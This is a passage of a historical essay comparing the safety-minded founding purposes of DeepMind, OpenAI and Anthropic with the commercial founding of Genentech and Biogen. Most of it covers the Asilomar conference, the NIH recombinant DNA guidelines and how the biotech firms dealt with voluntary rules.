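# Founding purpose in frontier AI labs and early biotechnology firms

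## Background: five companies and the rules they met

A company's founding purpose is the reason its founders gave at the start, in public or to their backers, for creating it. Most founders give a commercial reason. The founders of three leading artificial intelligence companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also gave a safety reason. They told the public or their backers that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that this was a reason to build it themselves. Biotechnology is an older example of an industry built on a technique that alarmed some of its inventors. The founders of Genentech and Biogen, two of the first firms to work with recombinant DNA, started them in the 1970s to make money from the technique, during a public argument over whether such work was safe.

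Comparing the five companies raises the questions of whether a founder's safety purpose makes a company more or less open to outside rules, and whether that purpose survives competition.

| Company | Founded | Founders | First funders | Stated purpose | Legal form at founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genentech | 1976 | Herbert Boyer, Robert Swanson | Kleiner & Perkins, a venture capital firm | Make and sell products of recombinant DNA, such as human insulin | For-profit corporation |
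| Biogen | 1978 | Walter Gilbert, Phillip Sharp, Charles Weissmann, Kenneth Murray and other scientists | Venture investors, including the mining company Inco | Turn recombinant DNA research into commercial products | For-profit company |
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Private investors, including Founders Fund and Jaan Tallinn | Build general artificial intelligence and apply it to other problems | British private limited company |
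| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Pledges from Musk, Altman and other donors | Develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, free of the need for a financial return | Nonprofit corporation |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | Private investors led by Jaan Tallinn | Do research that makes AI systems reliable, interpretable and steerable | Public benefit corporation |

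Genentech, Biogen and DeepMind were founded as ordinary companies, whose directors run the business for its shareholders. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and may not pay out profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit named in its charter. It can sell shares and pay dividends like any other company.

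### Recombinant DNA and the pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, usually copied inside bacteria. A bacterium keeps most of its genes on a chromosome but also carries small loops of DNA called plasmids. A researcher removes a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme, and mixes it with DNA from another organism that the same enzyme has cut. Some of the loops close up again with a foreign piece inside. The researcher then puts the altered loop back into a bacterium, and every time the bacterium divides, each daughter cell gets a copy. If the foreign gene is active, the cell makes the protein it encodes, and a vat of such cells can produce human insulin. Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the added DNA is usually less than a thousandth of what the bacterium already has,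 contrary to the popular picture of a creature half bacterium and half frog.

University scientists invented gene cloning. Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had an enzyme that left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut. Stanley Cohen, at Stanford, worked on plasmids. According to UCSF, the two realized they could combine their methods during a conference in Honolulu in November 1972. Within a year they and John Morrow, a Stanford graduate student, had copied frog DNA inside bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, treats that experiment as the turning point for both fear and commercial hope, because it suggested that bacteria could copy, and perhaps express, genes from any animal.

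The fear had started earlier. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes a June 1971 telephone call in which the microbiologist Robert Pollack objected to an experiment that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning. Berg's group wanted to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and one of his students hoped to copy the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the *E. coli* work. Two years later, when Boyer described the new joining method at a scientific meeting, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

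The outcome was a letter in *Science* in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to hold off from two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would mean giving up some worthwhile research. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the pause.

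Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors, four months after both had signed the letter. Stanford's licensing manager assured NIH that the university would use the patent to prevent misuse, though he conceded that the main safeguard was the conduct of scientists. Yi shows that few people in the field knew of the application when they met to discuss safety the following February.

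### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

That gathering was the Asilomar conference in Pacific Grove, California, in February 1975. About 150 scientists spent three and a half days deciding whether and how to resume the experiments. They relied mainly on two kinds of containment. Physical containment keeps an organism inside the laboratory with cabinets, airflow and airlocks. Biological containment, which Sydney Brenner of Cambridge championed at the meeting, uses organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement that most experiments could go ahead under safeguards matched to their estimated risk, and that a few should wait. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, who protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

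When David Baltimore opened the conference, he set aside both the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. Only about half a dozen of the participants whom Fredrickson lists came from company laboratories, such as those of Merck, General Electric and Searle. But the list also includes Boyer, who founded Genentech the next year, and Sharp, Weissmann and Murray, who helped to found Biogen. These founders had sat through the whole argument, so the lack of a safety purpose at their firms is weak evidence that they hadn't thought about safety.

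An NIH committee adopted the conference's statement the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines took another sixteen months. They banned some experiments and gave each of the others a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1 (ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory) to P4 (airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves). At the middle biological level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside.

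The NIH guidelines were technically detailed, but their legal reach was limited. When NIH (1976) released them on June 23, it described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and as governing its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. It only expected others to follow them. Other federal agencies soon did, and required the same of the researchers they funded. But the guidelines were not law, as *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explained to Congress, and they did not cover research without federal support. The agencies' power over a laboratory came from its grant, so they had no such power over a private company funded by investors.

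In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to extend the guidelines to private industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year and heard more than 100 witnesses, but none of the bills reached the floor of either chamber. A milder bill in 1980, which would only have required companies to notify the government of their work, got no further. Some cities and states made the guidelines mandatory themselves. Talbot's list includes Cambridge in Massachusetts, Berkeley and Emeryville in California, and the states of New York and Maryland. Elsewhere, companies that took no federal money could choose whether to follow the guidelines, and most did.

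The rules also loosened over time. NIH lowered the required containment in 1978 and twice more in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted nearly all work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which Johnson says about 80 percent of studies used. Talbot reported in 1983 that a decade of experiments had revealed no actual hazard. A later case study by Katja Grace, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, similarly concluded that the dangers that prompted Asilomar were effectively nonexistent. It added that the conference plausibly helped to avert regulation. The biotechnology firms complied with rules that loosened almost every year as the danger seemed to fade, so their record does not show how they would have behaved if the danger had been real and the rules had tightened.

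### Where the leading AI work happens

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. People call these companies "labs" out of habit, though OpenAI and Anthropic are large businesses and DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014.

Companies dominate frontier AI development, which was not true of biology in 1975. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which 87 came from industry, one from academia, and the rest from collaborations and other bodies. OpenAI produced 19, Google (including DeepMind) 12 and Anthropic 7. The count uses a hand-picked list kept by the research group Epoch AI, so it is not a complete census, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that industry produces far more notable models than academia.

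Berg saw this as a key difference between the two cases. Quartz reported his point that most recombinant DNA researchers of the 1970s worked in public institutions and could meet and speak their minds, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies. Private funding also gives the government less leverage. NIH could set terms because it paid for most of the research, but frontier labs raise their money from investors and customers, so conditions on federal grants would hardly affect them. Work done in private companies is also harder for outsiders to check. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their largest models.

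The two fields also differ in whether the rules or the companies came first. Recombinant DNA research had interim safety rules in February 1975 and full guidelines in June 1976. Boyer and Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, and most of the industry came later. Someone who started a biotechnology company in 1978 was entering a field that already had rules, even if those rules did not bind the company. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all started before any legislature had passed a law aimed at frontier models, so their founders could hope to help shape the first rules as well as obey them.

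How much we can learn about AI labs from early biotechnology firms is debatable. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with genetic engineering, nuclear technology, the internet and encryption, and found no perfect match. He thought the genetic engineering model might suit AI that is very dangerous but easy to obtain. For AI that requires vast resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, he looked to nuclear technology instead. Frontier models look more like the nuclear case by that test, at least while they are new. The biotechnology firms are still useful here, but only to show how companies founded for profit treated safety rules that they were mostly free to ignore.

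### What to look for

Founding purpose here means what the founders are recorded as saying, to whom, and when. It does not cover their private motives, which may have been mixed.

Mission drift is a lasting shift in a firm's conduct away from its founding purpose, so a single broken promise does not count. It can happen whether or not the firm changes its mission statement. Drift from a broad purpose, such as benefiting humanity, is hard to detect because almost any product can be said to serve it. Competition tends to push companies toward profit, which puts little strain on commercial founding purposes like Genentech's and Biogen's. Whether a founding purpose survives is therefore mostly a question about the three AI labs.

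Openness to governance is how far a firm accepts outside control over the risks of its work. It has four parts that an outsider can observe:

- The firm accepts binding law. The evidence is its testimony and lobbying on actual bills, including the amendments it asks for. General statements in favor of regulation count for much less.
- It admits outside inspection. What matters is who gets in, what they can see, and whether they may publish findings that the firm dislikes.
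- It discloses risks, including accidents and unwelcome test results, to the public or to a regulator.
- It keeps a rule when keeping it is costly, for instance when a rival is about to get ahead.

A firm can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. It might publish frank warnings about its products and still lobby against a bill that would act on them. The hardest test to pass, and probably the most telling, is whether a firm gives something up to keep a rule, since keeping a rule that requires no sacrifice reveals little about the firm. The 1974 pause passed this test because scientists in a fierce race for priority gave up experiments they wanted to do. Later compliance was less consistent. Yi notes that a team at Boyer's own university, which the guidelines did bind, broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene.

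Five firms are far too few for statistics. The two with a purely commercial purpose are also both biotechnology companies from the 1970s, while the three with a safety purpose are all AI companies founded since 2010. If the two groups treat rules differently, the cause could be the founders' purpose, but it could as easily be the technology, the political climate, the sums of money involved or the size of the feared harm. All five are also well-known firms that survived, so the table leaves out any firm that closed because its commitment to safety made it fall behind. Better evidence comes from following one firm over time, to see what changed when money or rivals arrived, and from comparing the three AI labs, which share a technology and a market but chose different legal forms. The reasons people inside the firms gave for accepting or resisting a particular rule can also help, though those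 people had an interest in making their reasons sound good.

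## How Genentech and Biogen were founded

When an investor first proposed building a company on gene cloning, a patent on the technique was pending and safety rules were on the way, but there was no product. Cetus, an older biotechnology company than Genentech, had been working with industrial microbes in California since 1971, with money from Standard Oil. *In Pursuit of Unicorns* (Harris, 2024) notes that Cetus took up recombinant DNA only after Genentech's founders had built a company around it.

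### Genentech

Robert Swanson was in his late twenties when he asked Herbert Boyer of UCSF for ten minutes. Dorey (1999), a lawyer who had led a Bay Area biotechnology association, dates the meeting to January 1976, while Harris dates it to mid-1975. *Pioneering medical breakthroughs with biotechnology*, a history by Genentech's investor Kleiner Perkins, describes Swanson as a young partner at the firm, but Harris writes that the firm had already let him go. Boyer thought that commercial use of his technique was perhaps ten years away, and Swanson kept asking why. They talked for about three hours, much of it in a bar, and by the end they had agreed to start a company.

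Each man put in $500, and they incorporated Genentech, short for genetic engineering technology, on April 7, 1976. Kleiner & Perkins then invested $100,000 for a quarter of the company, by Harris's account. Boyer later remembered it as $250,000 for a third, according to MedCity News. Thomas Perkins, who knew no biology, thought it very uncertain that the science would work, so his firm paid in stages. The first payment was meant to last about nine months.

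Thomas Kiley, the company's lawyer, recalls in Science History Institute's *Research interview with Thomas Kiley* (2013) that the original business plan had a single objective, which was to make human insulin in bacteria and sell it. Genentech had no laboratory, so Swanson spent the money on contracts with two institutions that did. Chemists at the City of Hope National Medical Center, near Los Angeles, would build the gene, and Boyer's group at UCSF would get bacteria to make the protein. City of Hope agreed that Genentech would own the patents on inventions by City of Hope's scientists. The University of California kept its own patents and would collect royalties, even on unpatented know-how. Kiley calls that last term a mistake by Swanson, who had negotiated the contract largely by himself to save money.

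The scientists Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura of City of Hope insisted on starting with somatostatin, a hormone about a third the size of insulin, because it was an easier test of the method. Swanson was disappointed because somatostatin had no market, but he agreed. The first attempt failed, apparently because the bacteria broke down the small foreign protein as fast as they made it. Riggs proposed having the bacteria make the hormone attached to a much larger bacterial protein, then cutting the hormone free. This worked in 1977. NHGRI's *1976*, a US government summary, describes the result as the first human protein produced in a bacterium.

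The success attracted Eli Lilly, which dominated insulin sales in North America. Lilly paid for the insulin work under a provisional agreement, and the companies signed the full contract only days before Genentech announced its human insulin on September 6, 1978. By then Swanson had given up on selling insulin himself, because a factory, regulatory approval and a large sales force would have cost more than venture investors were likely to provide. Lilly took over the product and paid Genentech royalties and milestone payments, so Genentech could sell fewer shares to raise money. For its next product, human growth hormone, Genentech made a deal with the Swedish company KabiGen but kept the North American rights.

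The Lilly contract put strict controls on the engineered bacteria, all to protect Genentech's income. Because it was still unclear whether anyone could patent a living organism, Kiley and Swanson treated the deal as a sale by installments. Lilly would pay royalties for twenty years toward the purchase of the microorganism, whether or not any patents were granted. Lilly also promised to use the bacteria only for insulin. If Lilly made as little as one gram of medical-grade insulin with an organism from another source, Genentech could end the agreement and take its bacteria back. Kiley says that Lilly later used parts of the organism to make growth hormone, and the two companies fought over it in court for years before Lilly settled.

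On October 14, 1980, Genentech sold shares to the public at $35, and within twenty minutes the price had reached $88. Harris gives a closing price of $56 and other accounts about $71, so the shares ended the day at least 60 percent above the offer price. The offering raised more than $38 million. Genentech had nothing on the market at the time, and human insulin did not go on sale until 1982.

### Biogen

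Biogen began when investors went looking for scientists. Ray Schaefer and Dan Adams, who ran venture investments for the nickel company Inco, had an early stake in Genentech and wanted a second company in the same field, preferably in Europe. They already knew Phillip Sharp, a young biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Biotech on the Move*, a magazine interview with Sharp, Hall (1999) reports that venture capitalists had asked him in 1977 to evaluate Genentech, then an obscure company with an idea most people thought preposterous. In the spring of 1978, the same investors recruited him for their own company.

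Sharp brought in Walter Gilbert of Harvard, whose laboratory was trying to get bacteria to make insulin. The investors then toured Europe and listed about a dozen scientists, who met in Switzerland in 1978 to discuss whether a company made sense. In *Oral History Interview with Walter Gilbert* (Karasik, 2012), Gilbert said the group thought making human proteins in bacteria had become "technically possible and socially useful". They chose him to chair the scientific board, which he said had an unusual say in the company's policy and finances.

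Biogen began with about $750,000. Like Genentech, it spent its early money in university laboratories, but its own founders ran them. Charles Weissmann's group in Zurich worked on interferon, a protein that cells make in response to viruses and that many people then hoped would treat cancer. *Translating Emergent Technologies into Novel Therapeutics* (Umemura, 2025) lists early investors including the Boston venture firm TA Associates, Inco, the drug company Schering-Plough and the chemical company Monsanto. Schering-Plough was also a customer. A speaker in a Columbia University Libraries oral history (2006) recalls the publicity when Biogen produced active interferon in January 1980, and says Schering already had the worldwide rights.

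Gilbert became chairman about a year after the company started, then took over as chief executive in 1981 and left Harvard. He ran Biogen until the mid-1980s, took it public, and saw it grow from about 40 employees to about 400. According to *Biogen Inc*, a company history, Gilbert built up operations in Zurich, Geneva, Belgium, Germany and the United States that became unwieldy, and Biogen spent money at least as fast as it came in. Sharp kept his post at MIT, and two decades later he was still a Biogen director and head of its scientific advisory board. Sharp told Hall that what the founders had most underestimated was business acumen, meaning knowledge of where the technology fitted into drug development and how much to invest in it.

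### Profit, medicine and hazard

"Profit-driven" fairly describes how both companies raised money and chose products, but it describes the people less accurately. Boyer's father, a railroad man, used to ask him what good his research was. Hughes (2011) writes in *Genentech* that the question set Boyer thinking about practical uses, and that he and Stanley Cohen saw at once that bacteria might make plentiful insulin and growth hormone. Genentech's *Our Founders* says that nobody had recognized the technique's potential for new products before Swanson came along, which is hard to reconcile with Stanford's 1974 patent application. Gilbert gave medical reasons for working on insulin: supplies were short, and insulin from pigs and cows differs slightly from human insulin, so some patients formed antibodies to it and became resistant.

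These are recollections from decades later, by people whose companies had succeeded, and they probably flatter the speakers a little. But the companies can count as commercial even if the medical motive was real. People who want patients to have insulin can agree on nearly every decision with people who want a return on it, because both want the company to make and sell a lot of it. The motives did diverge over somatostatin, which the scientists wanted to make to prove the method. This delayed Swanson somewhat but then won him the Lilly contract.

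Sharp acknowledged that this harmony had limits. Hall asked him whether companies would choose to develop a vaccine for malaria, which killed about a million mostly poor people a year, or one for Lyme disease, which affected about 16,000 much richer people. Sharp answered that in the private sector, a technology that doesn't bring in revenue won't grow. But he saw no better route than private companies, because he thought large government programs rarely had the focus to develop a new drug.

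Concern about hazards differed from the other motives because it could require a company to make less of something or to wait. Several founders had shown this concern before they went into business. Boyer was one of the eleven scientists who signed the July 1974 letter asking for a pause. Gilbert told Karasik that when researchers first discussed putting pieces of a tumor virus into *E. coli*, he was among those who told NIH they worried that the altered bacteria could colonize people's intestines.

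Boyer's signature committed him to little that would hinder Genentech. The pause did not cover the cloning of human genes, for which the letter asked only for caution, so a company could work on making insulin without breaking it. By April 1976, NIH's interim rules had in any case replaced the pause. The signature is good evidence that Boyer took the possible danger seriously in 1974 and was willing to call publicly for restraint, but it is little evidence of what he would have done if restraint had meant giving up the company's main product.

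Neither Boyer nor Gilbert seems to have used the concern about safety as an argument for starting a company. The risks that Perkins remembered from his first talks with Swanson and Boyer were technical. Gilbert's account of the Biogen meetings covers whether the science was ready and whether the products would be useful, but doesn't mention accidents. Investors may have asked about safety and nobody thought it worth retelling. Still, there is no record of anyone telling Kleiner & Perkins or Inco that the technology was so dangerous that careful people should build it first, as the AI founders later said of theirs.

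The public alarm over gene splicing also helped Genentech. Kiley thought it made many of the big drug companies hold back, which left a small newcomer free to pick what he called "low-hanging fruit". Genentech had less to lose from the controversy because, unlike the established companies, it had no reputation or existing products to protect.

The structure of the two companies also gave safety no special place, and neither founding purpose required directors to weigh public hazard against returns. Biogen's scientific board came closest to an independent check, because it gave researchers real power over policy. But its members were the company's founders, the investors had picked them to find products, and much of the early money went to their own laboratories.

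The founders likely left out safety because they thought it was already someone else's job. A biologist who had helped hand the problem to NIH in 1974 could start a company two years later without feeling that it needed its own safety mission. Boyer did take part in the wider debate. The Pacifica Radio Archives catalogue entry *Boyer, Herbert W* lists him on a panel about public policy and recombinant DNA research, broadcast in about 1977.

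### Objections from other scientists

Many of the founders' colleagues disliked what they were doing, but the dispute inside the universities was mostly about money. Harris describes jealousy and political sensitivity at UCSF around Boyer's links with Genentech. The arrangement was awkward from the start because the company had paid for work in Boyer's university laboratory. Once Genentech had its own laboratories, Boyer kept their work separate from his research at UCSF, but he stayed on the company's board and the resentment continued. Harris adds that some of the faculty who resented Boyer later went into business themselves.

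The University of California also had a financial grievance. When the somatostatin experiment worked, the official in charge of the university's patents was dismayed to learn that the application named no inventor from the university. Kiley, Genentech's own lawyer, had to decide who had invented what, and he had credited Riggs and Itakura at City of Hope, whose patents belonged to Genentech. A patent attorney for the university later reviewed the records, and Kiley took the university's silence afterward to mean that the attorney agreed with him. Even if Kiley's decision was right, it shows why people worried about companies working inside university laboratories.

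Harvard had the most public version of this argument in the fall of 1980, when it considered becoming a part owner of a company that two of its molecular biologists, Mark Ptashne and Tom Maniatis, were planning. Discoveries by Harvard professors were about to make a lot of money for other people, and a shareholding would bring some of it back to the university. Faculty members objected that it would create conflicts of interest. A university that owns part of a professor's company has a financial reason to favor that professor over colleagues in promotions and laboratory space. It may also be slow to object if the company's needs start to determine what graduate students work on or when they can publish. Harvard's president, Derek Bok, dropped the plan that November.

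The decision kept Harvard out of the company, but Ptashne and Maniatis founded it anyway, as Genetics Institute. Umemura reports that a group of investors offered the company $6 million, and that Harvard remained ambivalent about academics in business. When American Home Products, a large drug company, bought Genetics Institute sixteen years later, it had 1,200 employees and annual sales of $270 million, according to *Gabriel Schmergel*, the Science History Institute's oral history of the company's chief executive.

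Gilbert told Umemura, in answer to the critics, that some biologists want to do immediate good, such as making a drug that will help somebody within their lifetime, and that the new companies, unlike universities, gave them well-paid jobs in which to do it. He also defended patents. A company might spend $100 million on a clinical trial, he told Karasik, and without a patent a competitor could then copy the drug without paying for a trial. He saw patents as a practical bargain in which society puts up with high prices for a time in order to get the drug at all.

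That is a reasonable defense of patents, but it doesn't fully answer the objection at Harvard, which was about who would judge a professor's work fairly once the university had a stake in it. Neither side said much about biological hazard. The public fight over that took place in the city of Cambridge and was largely over before Biogen existed.

### The sale of Genentech

Genentech stayed independent for fourteen years. It had invested heavily in tPA, a protein that dissolves blood clots in heart attack patients, and Kiley remembers that the company expected a very large market. Sales fell short of the forecasts while research costs kept rising. In 1990 Genentech sold 60 percent of itself for about $2.1 billion to Roche, a Swiss drug company that had been a partner since before the share offering. Roughly a quarter of that went to Genentech as new capital, and the rest went to its shareholders.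 Roche bought the remaining shares in 1999, sold some of them back to the public within weeks, and in 2009 paid about $47 billion to own the whole company again.

Sharp told Hall in 1999 that Genentech was "no longer free-standing by any definition". He did not think this unusual. A typical biotechnology company raised venture capital, developed a technology, and licensed it to large partners that took the rights and much of the control. A few companies grew into full drug manufacturers, and such manufacturers acquired many of the others. Biogen was an exception. It relied for years on royalties from drugs that others sold, including the interferon it had licensed to Schering-Plough, and then brought out a different interferon of its own for multiple sclerosis. In 2003 it merged with Idec, another biotechnology company, to form Biogen Idec.

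Genentech's broader purpose, to make and sell products of recombinant DNA, survived every change of owner because Roche shared it and had more money to spend on it. The sale was therefore not mission drift. Swanson had also hoped that Genentech would make and sell its own drugs, but he had to compromise on that as early as 1978, when he let Lilly have insulin. The early investors got the return they wanted. The founders had never promised to hold back a dangerous product, so they could sell to the highest bidder without breaking their word. If they had made such a promise, they would have needed a way to make the buyer keep it.

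## How Genentech and Biogen dealt with safety rules

Genentech had to follow the NIH guidelines before it had its own laboratory, because its early gene cloning took place in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF, where the guidelines were binding. In 1978 the company set up in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco and hired its first full-time scientists. As a private firm it could then have ignored the guidelines, but they had already influenced how it would make insulin.

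### The insulin race

*Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern 1995) compares three groups that tried in 1977 and 1978 to get bacteria to make insulin. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at UCSF, and the third worked for Genentech. The two university groups copied natural genes. They extracted messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins, and used an enzyme to turn it back into DNA. Genentech's chemists, led by Keiichi Itakura at City of Hope, built their DNA from purchased chemicals. They kept a stock of ready-made three-letter pieces, each coding for one building block of a protein, and joined them together.

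The guidelines were much stricter about copying genes from animal or human tissue than about assembling them chemically. Copied material might include stretches of DNA that nobody had identified, and the scientists who called for the 1974 pause had warned that many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumor viruses. A chemist who assembles a gene knows every unit in it. According to Stern, the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech's scientists needed only minimal precautions. Anyone copying a human gene from tissue needed a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, and nearly all of those belonged to military biological warfare centers.

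Yi argues that this difference shaped Genentech's strategy. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, and Arthur Riggs of City of Hope later said that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan." But Boyer also had other reasons to choose synthesis. He, Riggs and Itakura had already worked together on a short piece of synthetic DNA before Genentech funded the work. Copying natural genes taught biologists more about how genes work, but that mattered much less to a company that wanted a product than to a university. The guidelines probably strengthened a preference that Boyer already had. Synthesis was still a bold choice in 1976, when the best-known artificial gene had taken 24 postdoctoral researchers nine years to make, but Itakura cut the time to weeks.

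The one proven violation in the race happened at UCSF. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, began cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid from Boyer's laboratory. NIH had approved the plasmid but had not yet certified it for use, and Ullrich may have confused the two steps. Stern says Rutter stopped the work when he heard about the problem, but Yi finds the scientists learned of it on February 4 and kept studying the clones into March. They eventually destroyed the clones, repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid, and published it without mentioning the first attempt. They had finished the second experiment only three weeks after NIH certified the new plasmid, so some people doubted they had done it as described.

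Genentech was not responsible for this, but it hired Ullrich the next year. A science writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that among the younger scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

Gilbert's group took the more expensive route. In 1978 it got bacteria to make and secrete rat insulin, and within weeks Biogen agreed to pay for work on the human version. The human work required a P4 laboratory, which the city of Cambridge had banned the year before. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of local biotechnology rules around Boston, reports that Gilbert also feared the city's rules would delay him. Through Biogen's connections he secured a month at Porton Down, a British military research center. Four scientists went, but their source material had become contaminated while they were preparing to travel, and they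 discovered this only after doing much of the work, when it was too late to start again. Ullrich, who by then had funding from Eli Lilly, took his human insulin experiments to a Lilly site in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser, but his materials were also contaminated.

Genentech's scientists did not need to go abroad. They made the two amino acid chains of human insulin separately in bacteria, purified them and joined them. They succeeded at City of Hope on August 24, 1978.

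Yi suggests that someone else might have won if Asilomar had never happened. That may be right, though Stern thinks that even with clean material, Gilbert's group would at best have finished at about the same time, and with a method much further from commercial use. Gilbert obeyed the rule even though it meant a long journey and perhaps a smaller share of the credit, but he could not lawfully have done the work at Harvard. Genentech avoided both the rule and the hazard behind it by using a synthetic gene, which contained no unknown human or viral DNA. It is hard to blame the company for that, but its choice is weak evidence that it would have obeyed a rule that blocked its product.

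### The voluntary scheme

In January 1980 NIH added a section to its guidelines for companies that chose to follow them voluntarily. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, examined this scheme in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981). Participating companies had a biosafety committee review their projects and registered the projects with NIH, much as universities did. The university rules required at least five committee members, a fifth of them from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community, and barred members from reviewing projects in which they had a direct financial interest.

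Companies worried mostly about trade secrets, because American law lets the public request documents that a federal agency holds. NIH therefore let a company first show its papers to a health department official, who gave an informal opinion on whether the department would have to release them. If so, the official returned the papers, which meant a company could withhold information that the department did not consider secret. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts who advised the NIH director, discussed company applications in closed session. Some members stayed away because they objected to the secrecy, so the committee lost part of its expertise for those discussions.

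The rule that mattered most to manufacturers limited bacterial cultures to 10 liters. That was enough for most laboratory research, but a pilot plant needed at least 100 liters and a drug factory needed thousands. To exceed the limit, a company had to persuade NIH that the DNA had been thoroughly characterized and contained no harmful sequences. The company needed a new approval each time it increased the volume, even for the same project, which many in the industry thought pointless.

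The committee began reviewing these requests in September 1979 and worked for more than a year without an expert in industrial fermentation. At first it asked for details of laboratory practices and containment equipment. A year later it asked only which level of containment the company would use, and left the company's own biosafety committee to judge whether the plant met it. Some early approvals allowed NIH to inspect the plant, and at least one inspection took place. After September 1980, members of the advisory committee could still visit, but only to gather information.

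Genentech and Lilly were among the companies that submitted proposals for large-scale production under the scheme, according to LeRoy Walters, a former member of the advisory committee, in his foreword to Donald Fredrickson's memoir *The Recombinant DNA Controversy* (2001). Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, was pleased in retrospect that the committee had helped prevent delays between laboratory and factory. This was an unusual achievement for a safety body, and it helps explain why companies cooperated. Approval from NIH's experts was also useful to a firm that had to reassure its neighbors and partners.

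A company that broke the rules faced no penalty under the scheme, whereas university scientists could lose their grants. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in an unauthorized attempt to treat two patients in 1980, NIH penalized his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years.

Some of the advisory committee's members disliked leaving compliance to the companies. In May 1979 the committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making the guidelines mandatory for everyone, but Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, went ahead with the voluntary plan. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because it gave NIH's approval to projects that NIH had no power to control.

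The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the guidelines, but it recognized that NIH had few ways of finding out because its monitoring of approved projects was limited. The Office attributed the companies' apparent compliance mostly to self-interest. If someone were hurt, a court would probably use the guidelines to decide whether the company had been negligent. Widespread violations might also revive the push for a federal law. Drug companies already took similar precautions to prevent contamination of their products, so the large-scale rules added little to their costs. The Office worried more about companies that entered the field later, because they had not experienced the years when legislation seemed inevitable and they might take shortcuts to catch up.

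Stanford and the government also tried to use patents to influence companies. Cohen told a scientific meeting in June 1976 that Stanford intended to license its gene cloning patent only to companies that followed the NIH guidelines. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a government paper, described a similar bargain, in which the government could examine private firms' patent applications faster if the firms certified that they complied with the guidelines, in whole or in part.

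### The federal bills

The government needed such bargains because Congress never passed a recombinant DNA law, although it looked likely to in the spring of 1977. Time's *Doomsday* (1977) reported that a federal law was coming and would probably restrain industry laboratories as well as universities.

The leading bills would have let the research continue under regulation, so their opponents were fighting legal enforcement rather than a ban. University biologists and their allies in government dominated this debate. Cohen had supported a voluntary pause by signing the 1974 letter, but Yi notes that he was heavily involved in opposing legislation. By then he also had commercial ties, as a scientific adviser to Cetus in Berkeley.

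In 1977, Genentech was too new to have much influence on the federal bills, and Biogen did not yet exist. The Office of Technology Assessment says that companies in the field wanted to avoid legislation, and both firms benefited from the bills' failure whether or not they lobbied against them. Their record on the bills is therefore weak evidence of how open they were to binding law.

Existing laws filled only part of the gap. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could regulate any drug made with recombinant DNA, and it required a full new application even if the product was identical to an approved one. Lilly, which handled the approval of human insulin, had to accept this. But the FDA's powers were meant to protect patients, and probably did not cover workers or people living near a factory. Workplace safety law covered recognized hazards and significant risks, but not hypothetical ones.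 The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate new chemical substances, but in 1977 its head doubted that Congress had meant to include living bacteria.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

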